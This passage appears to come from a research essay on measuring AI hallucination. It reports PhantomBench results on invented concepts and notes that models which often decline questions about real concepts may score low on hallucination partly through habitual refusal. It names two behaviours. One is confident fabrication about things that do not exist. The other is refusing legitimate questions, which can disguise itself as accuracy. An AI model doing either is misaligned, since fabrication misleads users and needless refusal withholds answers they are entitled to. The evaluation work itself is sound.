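Questions about things that don't exist separate confident error from accuracy more fully, since no model can know the answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about invented concepts. Gemma 3 hallucinated on 73.3% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. Across the models, the rate was 33.4% when a question asked what a concept meant and 16.2% when it asked whether the concept existed. Models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. A low rate may therefore partly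 reflect a general habit of refusing, so a fair test needs to include real concepts as well.

Matching models by accuracy would also matter in a study of whether positional errors and confident errors occur in the same models. Weak models may make more of both simply because they know less. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index already includes suitable tests, a version of AA-Omniscience and a test of whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are moved or reworded. Researchers could compare the separate scores among models of similar accuracy, although these tests score decisions, not claims in free text.
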